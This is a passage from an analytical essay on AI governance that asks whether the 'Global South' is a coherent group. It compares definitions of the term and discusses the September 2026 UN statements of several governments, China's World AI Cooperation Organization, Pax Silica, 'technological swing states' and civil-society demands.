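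People have gained most from regional bodies where they could bring a case. In 2022 the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS ruled that Nigeria had acted unlawfully by suspending Twitter, after a Nigerian organisation and several journalists sued. In 2023 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised a right to control one's personal data, in a case about Colombian intelligence agencies that had spied on human rights lawyers. Neither court needed a treaty on AI, and lawyers could use the same rights against a government that misuses an AI system. Southeast Asians cannot bring such a case to a regional body, because ASEAN's human rights commission cannot rule on individual complaints.

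## How far the Global South is one group

Governments in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia have chosen different AI rules, funders and models to build on. Diplomats, activists and scholars still speak of one Global South, and much of the criticism of AI governance relies on the term.

The term "Global South" became popular only recently. Haug, Braveboy-Wagner and Maihold (2021), in *The ‘Global South’ in the study of world politics*, searched a database of academic publications for the phrase in titles, abstracts and keywords, and found one publication in 1994, 30 in 2005 and more than 1,600 in 2020. They call the Global South a "meta category", a broad label for dividing up the whole world before any finer classification. They complain that most authors neither define the term nor explain what it adds to their analysis.

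### Four definitions

The simplest definition of the Global South is every country with an income below some threshold, such as the World Bank's line for high-income countries. In 1980, a commission led by the former West German chancellor Willy Brandt popularised this view by drawing a line across the world map between rich and poor countries.

Other writers define the South by its colonial past. They often trace its political beginnings to the 1955 conference in Bandung, Indonesia, where 29 Asian and African governments met without the colonial powers.

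Diplomats tend to define the Global South by membership of the Group of 77 (G77). This definition has the advantage of an official list, but the list reflects governments' choices. Mexico and South Korea left the G77 when they joined the OECD in the 1990s, while Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica stayed in the G77 when they joined the OECD later.

Some activists and academics treat the South as a political identity that anyone who resists global capitalism or racial domination can share. Haug and colleagues cite research that traces this use to Gramsci's writing on northern Italy's colonisation of the Italian south. On this definition, underpaid data workers belong to the South wherever they live, but a poor country's finance ministry may not.

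Four countries show how differently these definitions work.

| | Argentina | China | Singapore | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank income group, July 2025 | Upper-middle | Upper-middle | High | High |
| Colonial past | Spanish colony until 1816 | Never wholly colonised, but lost ports and territory to foreign powers | British colony until 1963 | Under British protection until 1971 |
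| Group of 77 | Founder member | On the group's list, but calls itself a partner | Member | Member |
| Political identity | Turned down an invitation to join BRICS in 2023 | Government describes China as part of the Global South | In the Non-Aligned Movement since 1970, outside BRICS | Joined BRICS in 2024 |

Brazil, Russia, India and China founded BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies. The Non-Aligned Movement brought together countries that stayed out of both Cold War alliances.

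Only the G77's list includes all four of Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, China and Argentina. Defining the South by income excludes Singapore and the Emirates, and China was so close to the high-income threshold in 2025 that a small rise in income would exclude its 1.4 billion people too. Argentina is hard to classify by colonial history, because its own army conquered the indigenous peoples of Patagonia in the nineteenth century.

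These differences affect the statistics that critics use. The count of 20 southern members on the UN's Scientific Panel, for example, includes nationals of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. TWAS's *Developing countries*, a list from an academy that promotes science in poorer countries, goes further and puts Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia in the South.

### Should scholars keep the term?

Sud and Sanchez-Ancochea (2022) report in *Southern discomfort* that researchers dislike the hierarchy in words such as "North" and "South". They would rather study what people mean by the terms than abandon them. In *The ‘Global South’ and research on world politics*, Haug defends the South as a relational category, one that draws attention to how wealth and power in one place are connected to their absence in another. He warns against labelling every study of Africa, Asia or Latin America as research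 on the Global South.

Other scholars would divide the category. Amitav Acharya, who developed the idea of norm localisation, distinguishes a "Power South" of countries such as China and India from a "Poor South". In a journal from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang suggest thinking in terms of "latecomer domains", fields in which a country is weak even if it is strong in others. A state might have capable regulators, for instance, but no chip industry. This idea suits AI well because it treats weakness as specific to a field. But it would also cover much of Europe, so it cannot replace "Global South", which people use partly to talk about empire.

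Haug and colleagues conclude that scholars should define the South separately for each issue. One contributor, Adriana Abdenur, did so for the UN's work on climate and security. She found that G77 members' interests had become too diverse for the category of the South to explain their positions, although it still helped show who lacked the money and staff to influence the agenda.

### What governments had at stake in September 2026

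AI offers a similar test. Jahangir and Hendrix collected statements that 11 governments made in New York that month, including eight from former colonies in the G77. The speakers did not say what their countries stood to gain or lose, so any account of their motives is partly guesswork.

Nigeria has more than 230 million people, most of them very young, and no company that builds frontier models. It would lose some of AI's benefits if rules delayed new models or made them more expensive, while the companies being restricted would be in other countries. Vice-President Kashim Shettima, speaking for President Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," but he acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war. Nigeria had also signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts on severe risk, so he was probably objecting to the order of priorities rather than denying the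 danger.

Pakistan could benefit if the leading AI companies slowed down, because it would have more time to catch up, but it would lose if they kept their best models to themselves in the meantime. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, therefore accepted slower development but not restricted access when he addressed the Security Council. Pakistan may have noticed the risk of losing access because it built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has long faced controls on the technology it can buy.

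Argentina wants investment, and in 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy announced plans for a data-centre project there worth up to $25 billion. President Javier Milei offered AI companies tax incentives, limited liability and "the commitment to not regulate preemptively", probably as much because of his libertarian beliefs as to attract investment. Argentina had earlier helped to draft the Council of Europe's AI convention, so its approach has changed while its colonial history and G77 membership have not.

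India has engineers, a huge market and subsidised chips, so it would lose more from limits on building models than from limited access to foreign ones. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models. He also said that India's partnerships "with the global South" would include AI, which India would like to help supply.

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and could not build a frontier model or pressure a company that does. Its main asset is a vote equal to every other state's, so Prime Minister Mia Mottley asked for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

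The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more to bargain with because it mines most of the world's cobalt. In 2025 it suspended exports for several months, then replaced the ban with quotas. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka linked AI infrastructure to such minerals and backed the UN's proposed fund. However, most cobalt goes into batteries for phones and cars, so Congo has more leverage over carmakers than over AI developers. Bangladesh, which has no minerals to offer, made almost the same complaint about an AI divide and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

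The definitions of the South do not predict these positions well. Nigeria and Pakistan are both lower-middle-income former British colonies, but they responded differently to calls for caution. Barbados is a high-income country and Congo is one of the world's poorest, yet both wanted a larger role for the UN or its smaller members. The boldest institutional proposal came from outside the G77, when President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI.

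Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, find that southern governments increasingly see AI as a practical tool for public services and growth. But rich countries see it that way too, so a shared interest in using AI for development does little to distinguish the Global South as a group.

### Who joined China's organisation

China's government works with the G77 at the UN, finances training for other developing countries and wants them to adopt Chinese technology. China is therefore a member of the South, its patron and a rival to some of its other members. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, reflects all these interests.

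The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Starr's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (2026) lists 28 of the first 29 signatories, and Xinhua names the other, Pakistan. Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

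| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
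| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

Starr does not specify which of the two Congos signed. Tanner and colleagues quoted participants as saying that few African countries had joined. This was only partly right, because although fewer than a fifth of Africa's states were among the first signatories, they made up a third of that group. By November there were 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

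President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South". Yet only about 30 of its members belong to the G77, less than a quarter of that bloc. Nigeria, Argentina, India and Barbados are not members. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) notes that India was the only one of the five early BRICS members not to join. Kapoor and Saad explain that India is in a difficult position because it has yet to develop its own AI capabilities and does not want to become dependent on someone else's.

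WAICO also has members that few people would place in the South, including Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Paul Kohlenberg and Nadine Godehardt, two of Haug's contributors, offered an explanation in 2021. They found that official Chinese sources increasingly defined the South by its relationship with Chinese initiatives, and that the South could then extend as far as Central and Eastern Europe. They argued that if this continued, the division between North and South might matter less than each country's relationship with China.

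China's offer to members is useful but modest. It has promised 5,000 training opportunities over five years, or about 27 a year for each of the other 37 founding members if divided equally. That could make a big difference to a small ministry in Lesotho but very little in Indonesia. China also plans AI application centres in several regions and wider access to its AI weather-warning system. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

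This help comes with commercial and political interests. According to India's World, Washington offers conditional access to countries it trusts, while Beijing invites nearly everyone and encourages them to adopt Chinese models, infrastructure and standards. Other members have similar hopes. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said he wanted to use the organisation to promote Russian AI abroad.

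One researcher in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful". That seems fair for now, since most members have yet to approve the agreement. How WAICO treats smaller members will be better evidence of whether it serves the South. If Zambia could use WAICO money to buy an Indian or American system, the organisation would be more than a sales channel for China.

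### Technological swing states

Ten of the 24 members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, belong to the G77: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, India, Panama, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. More than 90 G77 members belong to neither group. Kazakhstan, which is not in the G77, belongs to both.

Countries may find it harder to belong to both American-led and Chinese-led AI groups. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) cites a draft American letter, seen by Reuters, which warned partners that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The political scientist Dylan Loh told NTU (2026) that America and China had become much more willing to apply such pressure in public.

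A few countries may gain influence from this rivalry. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them technological swing states, meaning middle powers with both technological capacity and room to choose their partners. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Even developers cannot fully explain what a large AI model does, and companies and governments have reasons to keep models secret.
2. Regulators therefore rely less on explanations of the model and more on audits, certificates and disclosure, much as medicines regulators approve drugs that nobody fully understands.
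3. The United States and China cannot reliably check each other's capabilities or promises.
4. A country with credible institutions and ties to both can offer to certify systems, mediate or make different rules compatible.

Tran identifies three strategies that such countries use: delaying commitments, siding with different powers on different subjects, and brokering common standards. Her cases are South Korea, Singapore and India.

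The argument explains why a middle power might matter without building the best models, but the cases now fit it less well. All three countries have joined Pax Silica, and none has signed the WAICO agreement. They may still mediate, since Singapore in particular trades heavily with China, but Chinese officials now have more reason to doubt their neutrality. South Korea is an American ally and an OECD member, so swing states are not a subgroup of the Global South. They also differ from Wallerstein's semi-periphery, which he defined by what a country produces.

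Malaysia is a better example. It has 13 per cent of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging, and a former trade minister said that its neutrality included buying chips from both Nvidia and China's Huawei. Wong and colleagues describe Malaysia and Indonesia as having stayed out of the contest, although both had signed the WAICO agreement in July and had also accepted American terms on source code. They therefore deal with each side on different subjects, as Tran would expect. Indonesia's economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica.

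Most countries cannot do this. Wong and colleagues think building basic skills matters far more to Cambodia and Laos than hedging between suppliers. A swing state's success may hurt its neighbours, because a superpower that has won over Malaysia has less need to make concessions to Laos.

### What civil society groups asked for

People within one country can disagree as much as governments do. The Philippines, for example, joined Pax Silica, and protesters marched against it in Manila in August 2026.

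Three days before the first Global Dialogue, two coalitions of southern civil society groups published their own programme, which Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) summarises. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance made five demands:

- End "AI extractivism", their term for taking labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South to supply the AI industry.
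- Apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which comes from climate law. Every country has duties under it, but those that contributed more to the problem or have more resources must do more.
- Hold companies responsible for harm throughout their data and AI supply chains.
- Govern data in a way that makes the world more equal.
- Invest in public computing power for the whole world.

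The G77's statement in Geneva did not mention companies, whereas the civil society groups blamed a handful of American and Chinese corporations. The G77 could hardly have done the same, since it speaks as "the Group of 77 and China" and many of its members want those corporations to invest.

The demand for differentiated responsibilities is more surprising, because the governments of developing countries fought for that principle in the climate talks. It would turn the G77's request for voluntary funding into a claim about what richer countries owe. It would also raise the question of whether China should pay or receive money.

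The two texts overlap in calling for more infrastructure in poorer countries, and the Global South Alliance had separately asked the UN for finance and a plan for national capacity-building. Two coalitions also cannot speak for billions of people, most of whom have never heard of them. In their statement, they repeat the claim that American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of AI data-centre capacity, which goes beyond the evidence. Still, the statement shows that a scholar who quotes the G77 as "the voice of the South" has chosen the views of governments over those of some of their critics.

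### Can a divided bloc still bargain?

Defenders of the category can reply that negotiators do not need identical interests to work together. Oil importers stayed in the G77 in the 1970s even though expensive oil hurt them, because they expected to gain more from a large bloc than from acting alone. On this view, the disagreement between Nigeria and Pakistan about pacing matters little if both will vote for the same fund.

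The reply is convincing when the bloc has enough votes to decide the matter. The General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel with broad southern support, and Paraguay was the only developing country to vote against the appointment. Members do not have to give anything up to cast such a vote.

Bargaining over chips, market access or source code is harder, because members have to refuse offers made to them separately, and so far they have not done so. Nine of the ten partners that accepted American terms on source code belong to the G77. Each may have had good reasons, such as lower tariffs, but every agreement made it easier for the United States to ask the next country for the same terms. A smaller group with more in common, such as countries that share a language, might stay united more easily.

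### Which arguments depend on the category

Claims about what "the South" wants are the weakest. Pakistan's government supports pacing and Argentina's opposes early rules of any kind, so it is wrong to say that the North cares about safety while the South cares about access. A Brazilian on an expert panel cannot represent Laos merely because both countries are southern. Effoduh and Mudeyi's proposal that southern states develop AI together also faces difficulty, because some of those states compete for data centres and others have joined rival groups.

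Many other criticisms hold even if the Global South is not one group, because they concern particular relationships. The count of 118 countries outside seven initiatives does not depend on the term "Global South". The order that cut off Anthropic's models showed that foreign users depend on decisions in Washington, whether they live in Canada or Kenya. Kenyan moderators can show how they were treated without proving that Singaporeans have the same grievance. Cox's account of hegemony requires leaders and followers, but the followers can consent for different reasons.

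Only some postcolonial arguments depend on the Global South being one group. A scholar can trace how British rule affected Kenya's languages and labour market without relying on a worldwide category. It is harder to argue that colonialism explains the whole distribution of power over AI, because Singapore, a former colony, has joined the technological elite, and China, which was never wholly colonised, leads one side of the contest over AI.

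Proposals for redistribution need a category more than other proposals do, because somebody has to decide which countries pay and which receive. The 1992 climate convention listed the developed countries, and China, Singapore and the Emirates are still not on that list, although all three have become much richer since. An AI fund could avoid this problem by using measures that governments update every few years, such as income per person and how much computing power a country's companies own. Barbados might then receive help with computing power despite its relatively high income, and China would probably have to contribute.
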